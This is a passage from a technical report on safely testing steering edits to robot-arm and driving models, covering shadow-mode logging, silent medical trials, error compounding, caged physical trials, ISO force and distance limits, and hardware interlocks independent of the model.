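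*Towards Knowledge-driven Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes a version of shadow mode for cars in which a person drives and the model's decisions are compared with theirs. For testing an edit, the unedited model is a better reference, because a person's movements differ from the edited model's for many reasons unrelated to the edit.

The word "shadow" can also describe a test in which the system controls the hardware. *End Public 'Shadow' Driving!* (DeKort, 2019) uses "shadow driving" for a physical trial in which a person lets go of the steering wheel and watches the car drive itself, ready to take over. Anyone reading a claim that a robot passed a shadow test should check whether the tested system's commands reached the motors.

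### A steering test that ran this way

Häon and colleagues used this arrangement to measure speed on their UR5 arm, though as a way of comparing edits fairly and not as a step towards release. While the arm moved a toy seal onto a plate, the software computed the next action for every variant at once: the unedited model, the "slow" and "fast" edits, an edit to six randomly chosen neurons, and versions with extra words in the instruction. The arm carried out only the unedited action. (In their separate test of carrying height, the arm did carry out the edited actions.)

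Over ten rollouts, the proposed steps were smallest with the "slow" edit. With the "fast" edit, they were much like the unedited model's. The random edit made little difference, and changing the instruction had a weaker effect than steering. Every variant received the same images, so differences in the scene cannot explain these results. Comparing the variants by executing their actions would have required many more runs to average out such differences.

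The paper describes the "slow" edit as producing the slowest overall movements, but the measurements are of proposed movements. Suppose the unedited model moves the gripper 8 mm per step and the edited copy proposes 6 mm. If the arm really moved 6 mm, the next image would show it further from the plate than after an 8 mm step, and the edited model might speed up to compensate, continue at 6 mm, or stall. Shadow mode can't show whether the edit would make the arm move slowly and carefully or get stuck, because the unedited copy keeps the arm moving and the edited copy never receives an image of an arm that has stopped.

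### What live inputs can reveal

The clearest demonstration of what real inputs add comes from medicine, where the equivalent of shadow mode is a "silent trial", in which a model makes predictions about current patients that their clinicians do not see. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman et al., 2022) tested a model that reads ultrasound images of infants' swollen kidneys and predicts which will need surgery. The model's score was the chance that it rated a randomly chosen obstructed kidney above a randomly chosen unobstructed one, so guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.90 on held-out images from the original collection, but 0.50 on 523 kidneys in the silent trial, where it flagged every kidney as obstructed.

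The team first suspected that the new patients were younger and had more obstructed right kidneys. Giving the model each patient's age and which side the kidney was on raised the score only to 0.51. The main cause was the file format, because the original images were JPEGs and the new ones were PNGs. After the team saved the new images as JPEGs, the score rose to 0.85, and a retrained model reached 0.91 in a second silent trial on 711 kidneys.

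If someone builds a steering vector for a robot from compressed recordings, but the robot's live camera supplies uncompressed images, the live activations may differ from those the vector was built for, and the edit could fail. Offline tests on the same recordings would not show this, but an hour in shadow mode could.

However, medicine has no settled protocol for robotics to borrow. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports on a worldwide review that found huge variation in how teams run silent trials and what they measure. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* also describes such trials as useful but not yet standardised.

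Shadow mode also makes it easy to look for rare extreme commands. A robot that chooses an action every 0.8 seconds makes 36,000 decisions in eight hours. If an edit causes the model to output a command for a violent movement once in 10,000 decisions, this would happen three or four times in that period, without putting anyone near the arm at risk. Eight hours at one bench cover only the situations that arise there, so it is better to spread the time across different rooms, objects and people.

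Anti-steerable inputs, where the edit has the opposite of its intended effect, are just as easy to find. Each logged decision includes what the model would have done without the edit, so a tester can count how often an edit for slower movement proposed a faster one, and see what those scenes have in common. The tester can also run several edit strengths side by side, as Häon and colleagues did with several variants, and measure how the proposed speed changes with strength in each live scene. An edit that speeds up the arm in 2% of scenes may be tolerable if those scenes all show empty tables, but not if they all contain a person reaching in.

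Shadow mode can test a monitor as well as an edit. In *Sim2Real-AD* (2026), a small network drove a real car while two components, which score the driving, processed live sensor data without affecting control. In the same way, a robotics team could test the safety model that sorts its disagreements and learn how often that model raises false alarms before relying on it.

### Added delay

An edit takes time to compute, and a delayed command acts on a scene that has already changed. Buurmeijer and colleagues report that the median time over 50 runs of the network rose by about 1%. Zhou and colleagues timed several kinds of steering on $\pi_{0.5}$ and on Fast-WAM, a robot model of a different type. The last column below shows how far an arm moving at 20 cm a second would travel during the extra time.

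| Edit and model | Unedited | Edited | Added delay | Extra travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COAST, $\pi_{0.5}$ | 207.9 ms | 214.4 ms | 6.5 ms (3.1%) | 1.3 mm |
| SteerAct in the language-vision network, $\pi_{0.5}$ | 207.9 ms | 223.8 ms | 15.9 ms (7.6%) | 3.2 mm |
| SteerAct in the same part of Fast-WAM | 372.6 ms | 415.7 ms | 43.1 ms (11.6%) | 8.6 mm |
| SteerAct in the action expert, $\pi_{0.5}$ | 207.9 ms | 278.1 ms | 70.2 ms (33.8%) | 14 mm |

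The action-expert version is probably the slowest because it steers at every step where the expert refines its movements. A few millimetres hardly matter when an arm is crossing a table, but a difference of 14 mm could make a gripper close on the fingers holding a handle instead of on the handle.

Neither group took these measurements in shadow mode. Both used powerful graphics cards, and the computer on a mobile robot may well be slower. They also reported typical delays, but safety depends on the slowest decisions. SteerAct, for example, searches for a value of α only when both of its gates are open, so its longest delays probably come when a run is already going wrong. A shadow log records the full range of delays on the robot's own computer, as long as the two copies of the model do not compete for the same processor.

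### Situations that never enter the log

The simulated arm described at the start of this report carried a mug too low to put it in a microwave. An edit to raise the mug would look excellent in shadow mode. At each decision the mug is too low, and the edited copy correctly proposes lifting it a little. The unedited copy then moves the arm, so the mug stays low and the cameras never show it close to the microwave's roof. The log contains no sign of the collision that happened when the edited copy controlled the arm.

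Shadow mode tests the edited model only in situations that the unedited model creates. People also react to the arm's actual movements, which the unedited model controls. Someone passing a cup to the robot adjusts to those movements, so the test doesn't show whether they would flinch at the edited model's movements.

Shadow mode has a further problem with edits that respond to the run, because the robot doesn't carry out their corrections. With SteerAct, the run goes on resembling a failure, so the gates stay open longer than they should. A feedback controller meant to raise the arm detects no response and keeps increasing α towards its cap. For an edit that stays off until triggered, the log is accurate up to and including the first correction. Later entries show how the edit responds when its corrections have no effect on the robot.

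Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) note in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that errors compound for learned driving models, as they do for robot arms, and can lead the car off its route or into a collision.

In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Ross and Bagnell worked out how bad this can get for a model that imitates an expert. To apply their argument to an edit, let the unedited model take the expert's place. Let ε be the chance, at each decision in a shadow log, that the edited copy disagrees by enough to change what happens next. Until the first such disagreement, both models would face the same situations. After it, in the worst case, every remaining decision goes badly. If a run has $T$ decisions, the expected number of bad ones is at most

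$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon\,(T-t+1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \le T^2\varepsilon$$

For a run of 100 decisions with a disagreement rate of 1 in 1,000, simply multiplying the two gives an estimate of 0.1 bad decisions, while the $T^2\varepsilon$ limit is 10. With 200 decisions, the simple estimate doubles to 0.2 and the limit quadruples to 40.

This is a worst case, and a robot that recovers from small errors will do far better. But the bound rules out nothing for an edit that acts often. Once ε reaches 1 in 100 in a run of 100 decisions, the bound allows all 100 to be bad. An edit that makes every movement a little slower or higher has a far larger ε than that. A low disagreement rate is good evidence only for edits that rarely act, and only over short runs.

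How quickly errors grow depends on something the log does not contain. Suppose an edit pushes the gripper 2 mm too far to the left at every decision. In shadow mode the unedited copy keeps the arm on course, so the log shows 2 mm each time. If the edited copy drove, its offset after each decision would be

$$e_{t+1} = r\,e_t + 2\text{ mm}$$

where $r$ is the share of the existing offset that the model leaves uncorrected.

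| How the edited model responds to being off course | $r$ | Disagreement in the log | Offset after 30 decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrects half the offset each time | 0.5 | 2 mm | 4 mm |
| Does not correct it | 1.0 | 2 mm | 6 cm |
| Makes it 10% worse each time | 1.1 | 2 mm | 33 cm |

All three edits leave the same log, although one is harmless and another could sweep a glass off the table.

### How well open-loop scores predict driving

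Self-driving car researchers have measured this gap directly by scoring models on recordings and then letting them drive. In *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models*, Codevilla, López and colleagues (2018) trained 45 models to steer through a simulated town. They compared each model's average squared error in steering angle, measured on recordings of an expert driver, with how often it reached its destination. Among the half of the models with the lowest error, the correlation had a magnitude of only 0.39. It would probably have been higher across all the models, but a developer would be choosing between the ones with low error.

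Two driving models had similar prediction errors, but one completed most of its trips and the other crashed on every trip, typically because it turned at the wrong time or in the wrong direction. A brief, large error hardly changes an average, so a shadow report should include the worst disagreements as well as the mean.

*Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) collects published results for newer systems. For seven of them, it compares path error, the distance between the planned and recorded paths, with a closed-loop driving score, and reports a rank correlation of −0.36. A perfect predictor would give −1, because a smaller error should mean a better score. Recalculating from the paper's seven pairs of figures gives −0.14. The system with the smallest error had the second-worst driving score. Seven systems are too few to prove that path error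 is useless, but these results give no reason to trust it as a predictor of the closed-loop driving score.

A score based on predicted consequences did much better. It has the form

$$\text{score} = NC \times DAC \times \frac{5\,TTC + 2\,C + 5\,EP}{12}$$

where $NC$ stands for causing no collision, $DAC$ for staying on the drivable area, $TTC$ for keeping enough time to avoid a crash, $C$ for comfort and $EP$ for progress. Because the first two multiply everything else, a predicted crash can reduce the whole score to zero. Across eight systems, this score had a rank correlation of 0.90 with closed-loop driving. With so few systems, the usual approximation puts the true value anywhere from about 0.5 to 0.98. The systems also differed in cameras, training data and design, and the closed-loop driving took place in a simulator.

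The collision part of the score had a correlation of only 0.45, but all eight systems scored between 97.8 and 99.5 on it, so it barely distinguished them. The closed-loop score also penalises slow driving. SafeDrive, the system with the best collision record on the recordings, came fifth of eight in the closed-loop test. Wang, Jiang and colleagues attribute this to excessive caution. They suggest that driving slightly too slowly for four seconds barely lowers the open-loop score, but on a full route it can mean missing a green light, falling behind and running out of time. An edit that slows an arm could have a similar delayed effect, for instance if a moving belt carries the object out of reach.

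Shadow mode may work better for edits than these studies suggest. The same paper cites a finding from Waymo, the self-driving car company, that open-loop error and closed-loop failures are closely related within a single family of models, and an edited model has the same design as the unedited one. However, Waymo varied the amount of training data and computing power, which is a different kind of change from editing a few activations. Until someone measures the relation for edits, it makes sense to score a shadow log by what each proposed path would hit, spill or squeeze, and to treat distance from the unedited path as secondary.

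### Looking beyond the unedited model's path

Codevilla and colleagues also raised the correlation from 0.39 to 0.54 by testing on recordings in which the expert's steering had been deliberately disturbed. Including views from two side-facing cameras as well raised it to 0.77. Both changes add views of the road from slightly off course, so the test includes the model's attempts to recover.

A robotics team can do something similar by having the driving controller make small, safe detours, or by having a person guide the arm into positions that the edit is likely to produce, such as holding an empty plastic mug just below the microwave's roof. If the edited copy still proposes going up, the tester has found the collision without causing it. The tester can also estimate $r$ by moving the arm 3 cm off course and seeing whether the edited copy proposes moving back. These detours carry physical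 risks of their own, so the team should make them in a cleared area with soft objects.

Simulation can continue a scenario past the point where the log stops. In *VP-AutoTest* (2025), a test car was turning left at a junction when its safety driver took over and braked for an oncoming vehicle. From that moment, the platform continued the turn in a virtual copy of the junction, with the driving algorithm in control. In the simulation, the oncoming vehicle slowed to let the car through, and the car completed its turn safely.

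To test an edit further, the tester can load the scene from each serious disagreement into a simulator and let the edited copy continue in closed loop. This recovers some of what shadow mode misses, but the result is only as reliable as the simulator. For example, a left turn might be safe in simulation because another simulated vehicle yields, when a real driver might not.

### What a shadow log can decide

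A shadow log is enough to reject an edit that proposes dangerous movements in response to real images, has the opposite of its intended effect in scenes with people or fragile objects, or responds too slowly on the robot's own computer. The tester can also reject an edit whose proposals are no different from the unedited model's, because a physical trial would add risk without any benefit. Some of these rejections will be wrong. The edited copy may propose something dangerous in a position it would never have reached if it had been controlling the arm, or a feedback edit may reach its maximum strength only because the arm was not carrying out its proposals. The tester can check those cases in simulation before discarding the edit.

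Approval requires evidence that the log cannot provide, because a movement that the arm never made has no outcome to check. In a silent medical trial, Kwong and colleagues could wait to see which infants had surgery and compare that with the model's predictions. Even in medicine, though, *TRIAGE* separates silent evaluation, which can detect a shift in the data, from studies in which clinicians see the predictions and researchers measure what changes for patients.

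Running the test for longer doesn't solve this, because another thousand hours would just add more situations created by the unedited model. The tester still wouldn't know how the edited model responds to the results of its own movements, and can only find out on real hardware by letting the edited model move the arm.

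## First physical trials in a constrained workspace

The edited model first drives a real robot in a constrained workspace, which limits the damage it can do. The hardware trials published so far are small, and researchers ran them to demonstrate steering methods, not to clear an edit for wider use.

### Edits to height, grasp and choice of object

In the height test by Häon and colleagues, a UR5 arm picked up a toy penguin and put it in a basket while the researchers recorded the gripper's greatest height. They ran ten rollouts for each condition: the "low" edit, the "high" edit, no edit, an edit to six randomly chosen neurons, and an instruction with "low" or "high" added at the front. The "low" edit produced the lowest paths. The "high" edit and the random edit both produced about the same heights as no edit.

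The arm could carry the toy high, because its training data contained 25 demonstrations at each of three heights. Häon and colleagues suggest that the model may already treat its usual path as a high one. Whatever the reason, two edits built the same way and set to the same strength had very different effects, so an edit and its opposite each need their own trial. The random control used the same six neurons throughout, and a different set might have had a larger effect.

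Two other groups have since tried this method on different arms. Jin and colleagues tried to use it to steer a Mobile ALOHA arm towards red or yellow chips. They ran ten rollouts per condition, with an instruction that named no colour. The results overlapped with those from six randomly chosen neurons. Naming the colour in the instruction worked better.

Buurmeijer and colleagues compared the method with their own, which applies the smallest shift that brings a prediction within its limits. They used the DROID platform, a standard arm and camera setup, and ran 50 rollouts for each figure below.

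| Desired choice | Unedited | Changed instruction | Clamped neurons | Smallest shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee mug by the handle, not the rim | 14% | 46% | 38% | 74% |
| Banana for a blender, not a metal fork | 52% | 40% | 64% | 100% |
| Glass bowl for an oven, not a plastic one | 48% | 62% | 94% | 100% |

The gains from the smallest shift are far too large to be due to chance. However, the researchers counted a run as successful once the arm had handled the chosen object and did not evaluate whether it completed the blender or oven task, so an edit that always made the arm pick up the right bowl and then drop it would score 100%. Fifty correct choices in a row are also compatible with a true error rate of about one in 17.

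The comparison has two further limitations. First, the researchers fitted each observer, the formula that predicts the choice from the activations, on the 50 unedited rollouts of the same task, so the result may not carry over to a new kitchen. For the mug, only seven of those rollouts contained a handle grasp. Second, the baselines did not include a random shift of equal size.

Clamping neurons helped in all three of these tasks, but in a simulated task with a wine bottle, the same method cut the preferred grasp from 28% of runs to 3%. Although the tasks differ too much to compare directly, a tester can't assume that a method that shifted behaviour as intended on one task will do so on the next.

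Other hardware tests, including those of SteerAct, COAST and *RoboIRS* (2026), mainly measured whether steering made a robot better at its tasks. When effects cannot be undone, where the arm went and what it touched matter more than task performance.

### An arm that goes to a remembered place

Grant and colleagues tested a much stronger edit on a UR10e arm. They first trained $\pi_{0.5}$ on seven tabletop tasks, which it completed in 160 of 210 unedited runs. They then recorded the activations of two late layers of the action expert during one task and wrote them over the live activations while the arm was instructed to do another. The two tasks were putting a soft toy in a bowl and stacking a grey block on a blue one.

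| Condition | Arm stacked blocks when told to move the toy | Arm moved the toy when told to stack blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded activations | 26 of 26 | 18 of 26 |
| No edit | 0 of 24 | 0 of 25 |
| Random change of equal size | 0 of 25 | 1 of 23 |

The controls make this the best-supported hardware result. Random changes as large as the real ones almost never produced the other task, so the recorded content must have caused the switch. In the eight misses in the last column, the arm also reached for the toy first, and did something else only after failing to grip its soft body.

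In simulation, the same kind of edit made $\pi_{0.5}$ follow the recorded task's path in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes. The hardware results agreed well with this, but only after an adjustment. The edit was weak on the real robot until the researchers also reused the random starting numbers from the recording. They had not done this in simulation, where the score compared only the direction of each movement, while a real gripper also responds to the size of the command.

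The researchers then moved the object 10 to 15 cm from where it had stood during the recording. In all 50 trials the arm went to the old position and closed its gripper on empty air, or on the wrong block if one was there. When the researchers swapped two blocks, the arm stacked them smoothly in the wrong order. Even a shift of about a centimetre made the grasp fail. The unedited model, given the instruction for the same task, reached the moved object, so the edit caused the arm to return to the old position.

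Adding a steering vector is a smaller change than overwriting whole layers, and may let the model respond more to the camera. But a vector built from recordings at one table can encode the positions of that table's objects as well as the behaviour the researcher wanted. In simulation, an equal blend of recorded and live activations still redirected 34 of 35 runs. The memorised features that Swann and colleagues found in $\pi_{0.5}$ could also cause the same fault.

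If the test always puts the mug where it stood in the recordings, an arm that locates the mug by vision will look the same as one that reaches for a memorized position. The layouts below distinguish the two cases.

| Layout | What a remembered position looks like |
|---|---|
| Object moved by 1, 5 and 15 cm | The arm's error grows with the distance moved |
| Object missing | The arm closes its gripper on empty air |
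| Different object in the old position | The arm grasps whatever is there |
| Two objects swapped | The arm completes the task with the wrong ones |
| Soft dummy hand in the old position | The arm squeezes the dummy |

The last row matters most outside the laboratory. Someone who takes a mug off the table may leave a hand where the mug was.

*VG-Steer* (Bucker, Anantharam and colleagues, 2026) gives a good example of how to vary positions. A UR5 arm had to put a cable in a bag. The researchers placed the cable at each point of a four-by-four grid, ran three trials per point for each method, and measured how far each position was from those in the training data. Their method adjusts the movements as the model generates them, without changing its activations, so it is not an internal edit, but the same test layout would suit one.

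| Distance from training positions | Unsteered | Steered |
|---|---|---|
| Less than 2 standard deviations | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| 2 to 4.5 standard deviations | 8 of 27 | 17 of 27 |
| More than 4.5 standard deviations | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |

A test at the familiar positions alone would have found no difference between the two. Such a test could also miss a harmful edit, whose effect might appear only in the middle band, where the model is competent enough to move confidently but not to compensate for a disturbance.

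Bucker and colleagues also recorded the first event that ended each failed run, such as a grasp of the wrong object, a missed grasp or a drop. Without steering, all 31 failures in the grid test were missed grasps. Steering removed more than half of these, and some of the remaining failures were drops later in the run. This is an improvement when the object is a cable, but dropping a glass beaker does more harm than failing to grasp it, so an edit can raise both the success rate and the number of breakages. A trial report should therefore count failures by what they would have damaged.

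The tester should run the edited and unedited models in random order within each layout. The light changes and cameras get bumped during the day, so if all the edited runs come after lunch, their results will include the effects of those changes.

### Steering only after something has gone wrong

Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026), in *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, tested an edit on a mobile robot outside the laboratory workspace. Their navigation model, AwareVLN, sometimes writes out its reasoning before it chooses a movement. In simulation, switching to the real robot's fisheye camera cut the share of decisions with written reasoning from 12% to 3%. A steering vector at strength 4 raised that share to 100%, while random vectors never raised it above 3%.

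Every trial on the real robot began with the unedited model. If an operator saw the robot commit to a wrong turn or get stuck in a loop, they switched on the steering and let it continue. The unedited model succeeded in 16 of 43 trials (37.2%). With steering, 16 of the 27 failed runs also succeeded (59.3%), raising the overall success rate to 74.4%.

The steered robot was getting a second attempt, and the study reports no comparison with the unedited model on a second attempt. If the unedited model had succeeded as often on the second attempt as on the first, it would have recovered about 10 of the 27 failures and brought the total success rate to roughly 60%. The real figure would probably be lower, because the failures are likely to include the harder routes. Even so, the results don't show how much of the gain came from the edit and how much from continuing after a failure. The study also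 reports no test of a random vector on the robot itself.

The design also cannot reveal harm. Steering followed only failures, so the combined success rate could rise but not fall, even if the edit would have ruined runs that were going well. To fix both problems, the operator could randomly choose between the edit, a random vector and no edit after each failure, and switch the edit on from the start in some runs.

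Waiting for a visible failure was reasonable here because a robot can drive back from a wrong turn, but an arm holding a full beaker may show no sign of failure until it has dropped the beaker.

### Sorting tasks by whether they can be reset

The first physical trials should use tasks whose starting state a person can restore. Robots trained by reinforcement learning need constant resets, so research in that field offers two ways to estimate in advance whether a task can be reset.

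In *Leave no Trace* (2017), Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues trained two policies together, one to do the task and one to return everything to its starting state. The reset policy also learns to estimate how likely it is to succeed from any given state, and it takes over when that estimate falls below a threshold. A tester can apply the same idea without training a reset policy, by using the unedited model or a scripted routine for the reset and stopping the run when the scene approaches a state from which that reset has failed before.

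In *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), Grinsztajn, Ferret and colleagues trained a classifier to take two observations from the same run and estimate the probability $p$ that the first came before the second. A block moves from left to right across a table about as often as from right to left, so $p$ is near 0.5 and the change is probably reversible. An intact mug always comes before a broken one, so $p$ is near 1.

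The method needs no labels, so it takes little work to run over old recordings, but it can flag harmless actions and miss harmful ones. Demonstrations usually show an arm putting a cup on a shelf and never taking it off, so the classifier would flag this harmless action. If no cup ever broke in the recordings, the classifier has no example of breakage to learn from. It is safer to use the method to generate a list for a person to check, and to add every breakable object by hand.

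A tester might then sort tasks like this, and move down the table only when the edit has passed the row above.

| Task | How to reset it | Worst likely result with a sound cage |
|---|---|---|
| Move towards an object without touching it | The arm returns to its starting pose | A bump against the table |
| Push a foam block between two marks | The arm pushes it back | A block on the floor |
| Put a soft toy in a basket | A person moves the toy | A toy on the floor |
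| Carry a plastic cup of water | A person dries the table and refills the cup | A wet robot |
| Seal, cut or pour something that cannot be reused | A person supplies a new item | One lost item per trial |

The chip test by Jin and colleagues belongs in the first row. The arm had to approach the chips but not grasp them, so the researchers could measure the edit's effect by distance. After each run, the arm returned to a stored pose. The soft toys used on the two UR arms belong in the third row.

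The reset needs its own test. Before any edited run, the tester can repeat the task and its reset 20 times with the unedited model and compare photographs of the scene. If small errors accumulate, a later edited run will start from a different scene, and the tester may blame the edit for the result. If a reset fails during the trials, the session should pause until someone has found out why.

Cheap substitutes also affect the result. The soft toy used with the UR10e could not break, but it was hard to grip, which caused the eight misses. A plastic mug has a different weight and sheen from a ceramic one, so the arm's motion and the model's activations may differ. It helps if the substitute matches the real object's weight, shape and colour as closely as possible and differs only in what makes the real one breakable.

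### Limits on space, speed and force

Standards for industrial machinery provide most of the rules for the workspace. ISO 10218 is the main international safety standard for industrial robots. Its 2025 edition incorporates the guidance on robots that work near people from ISO/TS 15066, a 2016 technical specification. Both documents first appeared long before any practice for editing a robot's model, but their physical limits apply no matter what produces the robot's commands.

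The standard distinguishes the space a robot could reach from the smaller space that limiting devices restrict it to. The restricted space has to allow for the elbow, the gripper and anything the gripper holds. An arm that keeps its fingertips over the table can still swing its elbow into the person beside it, as the injury in the OSHA case shows.

The limit also has to sit some way inside the real wall, because the arm needs room to stop. If the arm moves at speed $v$, takes $T_r$ seconds to react and then slows at a constant rate $a$, it travels

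$$d = v\,T_r + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

An arm moving at 0.25 m/s needs about 4 cm to stop, assuming a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a deceleration of 2 m/s². At 1 m/s it needs 35 cm, which is more than the depth of the table in the chip test.

The model cannot enforce such a limit because it observes the workspace too rarely. Jin and colleagues ran their arm at 30 commands a second and requested a new batch every 50 commands, so the model received a new observation only every 1.7 seconds. An arm moving at 0.25 m/s travels 42 cm in that time, far enough to cross their 34 by 76 cm table from front to back.

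A steering edit is a poor way to keep an arm inside a geometric boundary, because clipping the commanded movement is simpler and easier to check. Clipping performed well when Buurmeijer and colleagues limited how high a simulated arm could lift an object, though the lower limit needed a 4 cm margin so that the correction began early enough. Steering is more useful for choices that clipping can't make, such as whether to grasp an object by its handle or its rim.

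A speed limit of 0.25 m/s is a sensible start. ISO 10218 sets the same limit for manual operation at reduced speed, when a person may be close to the robot and holding a control.

Force limits depend on the part of the body. For a hand trapped between the robot and a hard surface, ISO/TS 15066 gives a maximum of 140 newtons, roughly the weight of 14 kg. For a brief blow to a hand that can move away, the limit is twice that. The specification limits pressure separately, because the edge of a metal gripper concentrates the same force on a much smaller area. These limits are based on the onset of pain, so they leave some margin before serious injury. They don't cover damage to objects. A paper cup collapses under a small fraction of 140 newtons, so each object in the workspace needs its own limit.

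All of these limits can hide the behaviour under test. Suppose an edit makes the model command 0.8 m/s, but the controller allows only 0.25 m/s. The arm moves gently, the next images show that gentle movement, and the run looks fine. The log should therefore contain both the command and the motion that followed. If a limit took effect during a run, the tester should count that run as a failure of the edit, because the limit kept the motion safe.

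### How far away people should stand

ISO/TS 15066 also gives a formula for the distance at which a robot must begin to stop as someone approaches. In slightly simplified notation,

$$S = v_h\,(T_r + T_s) + v_r\,T_r + B + C + Z$$

The first term is how far the person walks while the system reacts ($T_r$) and the robot stops ($T_s$). The specification sets $v_h$ to 1.6 m/s unless sensors measure the person's speed. The next two terms are the distance the robot travels at speed $v_r$ before it starts braking and the distance $B$ it travels while braking. The term $C$ allows for how far someone can reach into the area before the sensor detects them, and $Z$ covers errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

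The table uses the same reaction time and slowing rate as before, with $C$ set to 0.85 m, about the length of an arm, and $Z$ set to 0.12 m. These values are illustrative, and a real installation has to use measured ones.

| Part of the distance | Robot at 0.25 m/s | Robot at 1 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Person's walking | 0.36 m | 0.96 m |
| Robot before braking | 0.03 m | 0.10 m |
| Robot while braking | 0.02 m | 0.25 m |
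| Reach and position errors | 0.97 m | 0.97 m |
| Total | 1.37 m | 2.28 m |

An edit that makes the arm faster can make the existing fence distance unsafe. The safe-distance calculation should therefore use the highest speed the hardware allows, not the arm's usual speed under the unedited model.

The reaction time, $T_r$, has to be that of a stop circuit that works without the model. If the stop had to wait for the next batch in a set-up like the chip test, $T_r$ would be 1.7 seconds and the required distance at 0.25 m/s would increase to about 4.3 m.

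The first trials are simpler if everyone stays outside the fence while the arm has power and people enter only for resets. The formula then determines where to put the supervisor's chair and the gate sensors.

### Raising the strength in small steps

Even in a cage, the first physical trials should not start at the intervention strength that looked best in simulation. Jin and colleagues limited how far they scaled features on the real arm because strong settings had made the model collapse in simulation and could have caused large movements near people. When they turned a feature down in simulation, success fell from normal to almost nothing over a narrow range of scaling. They leave safe limits for hardware to future work.

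Sui, Gotovos and colleagues developed a rule for this kind of problem, called SafeOpt, in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015). It starts from settings already known to be safe and uses a statistical model to predict the results of others, with an estimate of how uncertain each prediction is. In a common simplified form, the tester may try a strength α only if

$$\mu(\alpha) - \beta\,\sigma(\alpha) \ge h$$

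Here $\mu$ is the predicted value of some safety measure, $\sigma$ is its uncertainty, $\beta$ sets the degree of caution, and $h$ is the limit. The left-hand side is called the lower confidence bound.

Suppose the measure is the smallest gap between a carried mug and the shelf above it, and the limit is 3 cm. After trials at strengths 0, 1 and 2, the model predicts a gap of 7 cm at strength 3, with an uncertainty of 1 cm. With $\beta = 2$, the lower bound is 5 cm, so the tester may try strength 3. At strength 5, the model predicts a gap of 5 cm with an uncertainty of 2 cm, so the lower bound is 1 cm. The tester has to wait to try strength 5 until results from strength 3 or 4 have narrowed the uncertainty.

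The tester must be able to record the measure without causing the harm, as with a clearance distance or the force on a dummy. A count of broken mugs gives no warning before the first one breaks. The measure must also stay within the safety limit in the worst layout, not just on average, because in anti-steerable scenes, where the intervention has the opposite of its intended effect, the danger may grow as the intervention gets stronger.

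SafeOpt works only if nearby strengths give similar results. Its original form makes this assumption explicit with a maximum slope $L$, which means the safety measure can change by at most $L$ per unit of α. The dose test by Grant and colleagues shows how the assumption can fail. They blended recorded and live activations in simulation, with 35 episodes at each strength.

| Strength | Runs redirected to the recorded task | Runs that completed the instructed task |
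|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 of 35 | 34 of 35 |
| 0.25 | 4 of 35 | 19 of 35 |
| 0.5 | 34 of 35 | 3 of 35 |
| 0.75 | 35 of 35 | 5 of 35 |
| 1 | 35 of 35 | 4 of 35 |

A straight line through the first two rows predicts that 23% of runs will be redirected at a strength of 0.5, but the actual figure was 97%.

A correct value of $L$ would have prevented this, but nobody knows $L$ before the trials begin, and using it would have required many runs. Between 0.25 and 0.5, the share of redirected runs rose by 86 percentage points, or about 340 points per unit of strength. Suppose the limit is 20%. With no redirected runs among 35, the true rate could still be about 10%, which is 10 points below the limit. The next step could then be no larger than 10/340, or about 0.03. At 35 runs a step, the tester would need hundreds of runs just to approach the threshold.

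Simulation can show roughly where the threshold lies, so that the tester can take small steps there and larger ones elsewhere. The real threshold may come earlier, so the small steps should begin well below the simulated one. A second measure can also give warning. In the table above, success at the instructed task had already dropped from 97% to 54% at a strength of 0.25, when few runs were redirected. A tester who stopped for any large change would have stopped there. But the collapse in the simulated height test by Babu and colleagues came without such a warning, so a normal result at one setting is weak evidence about the next.

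The cage must therefore withstand whatever the robot does with the edit at its strongest. Increasing the strength gradually saves equipment and time, and the physical limits protect people if that precaution fails. The software should also reject any strength above the highest one tested, including one chosen by a feedback controller. A pass at one strength applies only to the objects and layouts tested, so trials with a new object or layout should start again at a low strength.

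### What the cage takes out of the test

Most of the trial's safety precautions also make it less like the place where the robot will work. The fence keeps out people, who would reach across the table, hand things over and react to the arm's movements. A dummy hand can show how hard the gripper squeezes, but it doesn't move. After an edit, the robot could therefore behave well around the dummy hand but badly when a person reaches for the same mug.

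Testing with a single object on the table hides errors in choosing between objects. Bucker and colleagues put a cable, a banana and a spoon on the table and named one of them in the instruction. Their unsteered model, trained only on cables, went for the wrong object in 11 of 24 trials. Extra objects are easy and safe to add, so there is little reason to leave them out for long.

Trials with light loads don't show the mechanical effects of heavy ones. At the same speed and braking force, doubling the moving mass doubles the stopping distance, and a heavy object can make the arm lag behind its commands. The camera then shows the arm in a different position from the one the model commanded, in addition to any change caused by the edit. An edit that raised an empty plastic mug by 5 cm may raise a full pan by less, or make the arm swing as it corrects its position.

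Using unbreakable objects prevents the failures that testers most want to observe. Sensors can recover some of this evidence. For example, a tester can put a force gauge inside a plastic beaker and compare its readings with the force that breaks a glass one, to estimate how close the robot came to breaking it. Tilt sensors can do the same for spills.

It is best to reintroduce, one at a time, the things that the cage kept out: clutter first, then heavier objects, then a few breakable objects that someone is willing to lose. If the edit fails after two changes at once, the tester will not know which one caused the failure. People should come last, and only after the tester has checked that the devices that stop the arm still work when the model fails.

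## Hardware interlocks and limits outside the model

Once people work beside the arm, the devices that stop it become their main protection. Those devices must work even when the edited network fails, so they cannot depend on the network.

Suppose an edited model commands a dangerous movement once in 1,000 hours, and the interlock fails to block one dangerous command in 10,000. If the two failures are unrelated, a dangerous movement gets through about once in 10 million hours. The rate rises to about once in 100,000 hours if 1% of the faults that cause dangerous commands also disable the interlock.

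A monitor that reads the network's activations can easily have the same faults as the network. For example, the smallest-shift edit of Buurmeijer and colleagues moves the predicted lift inside its limits every time the model runs, so a stop circuit triggered by that prediction would never fire, even if the arm were pressing against a shelf.

### The Therac-25

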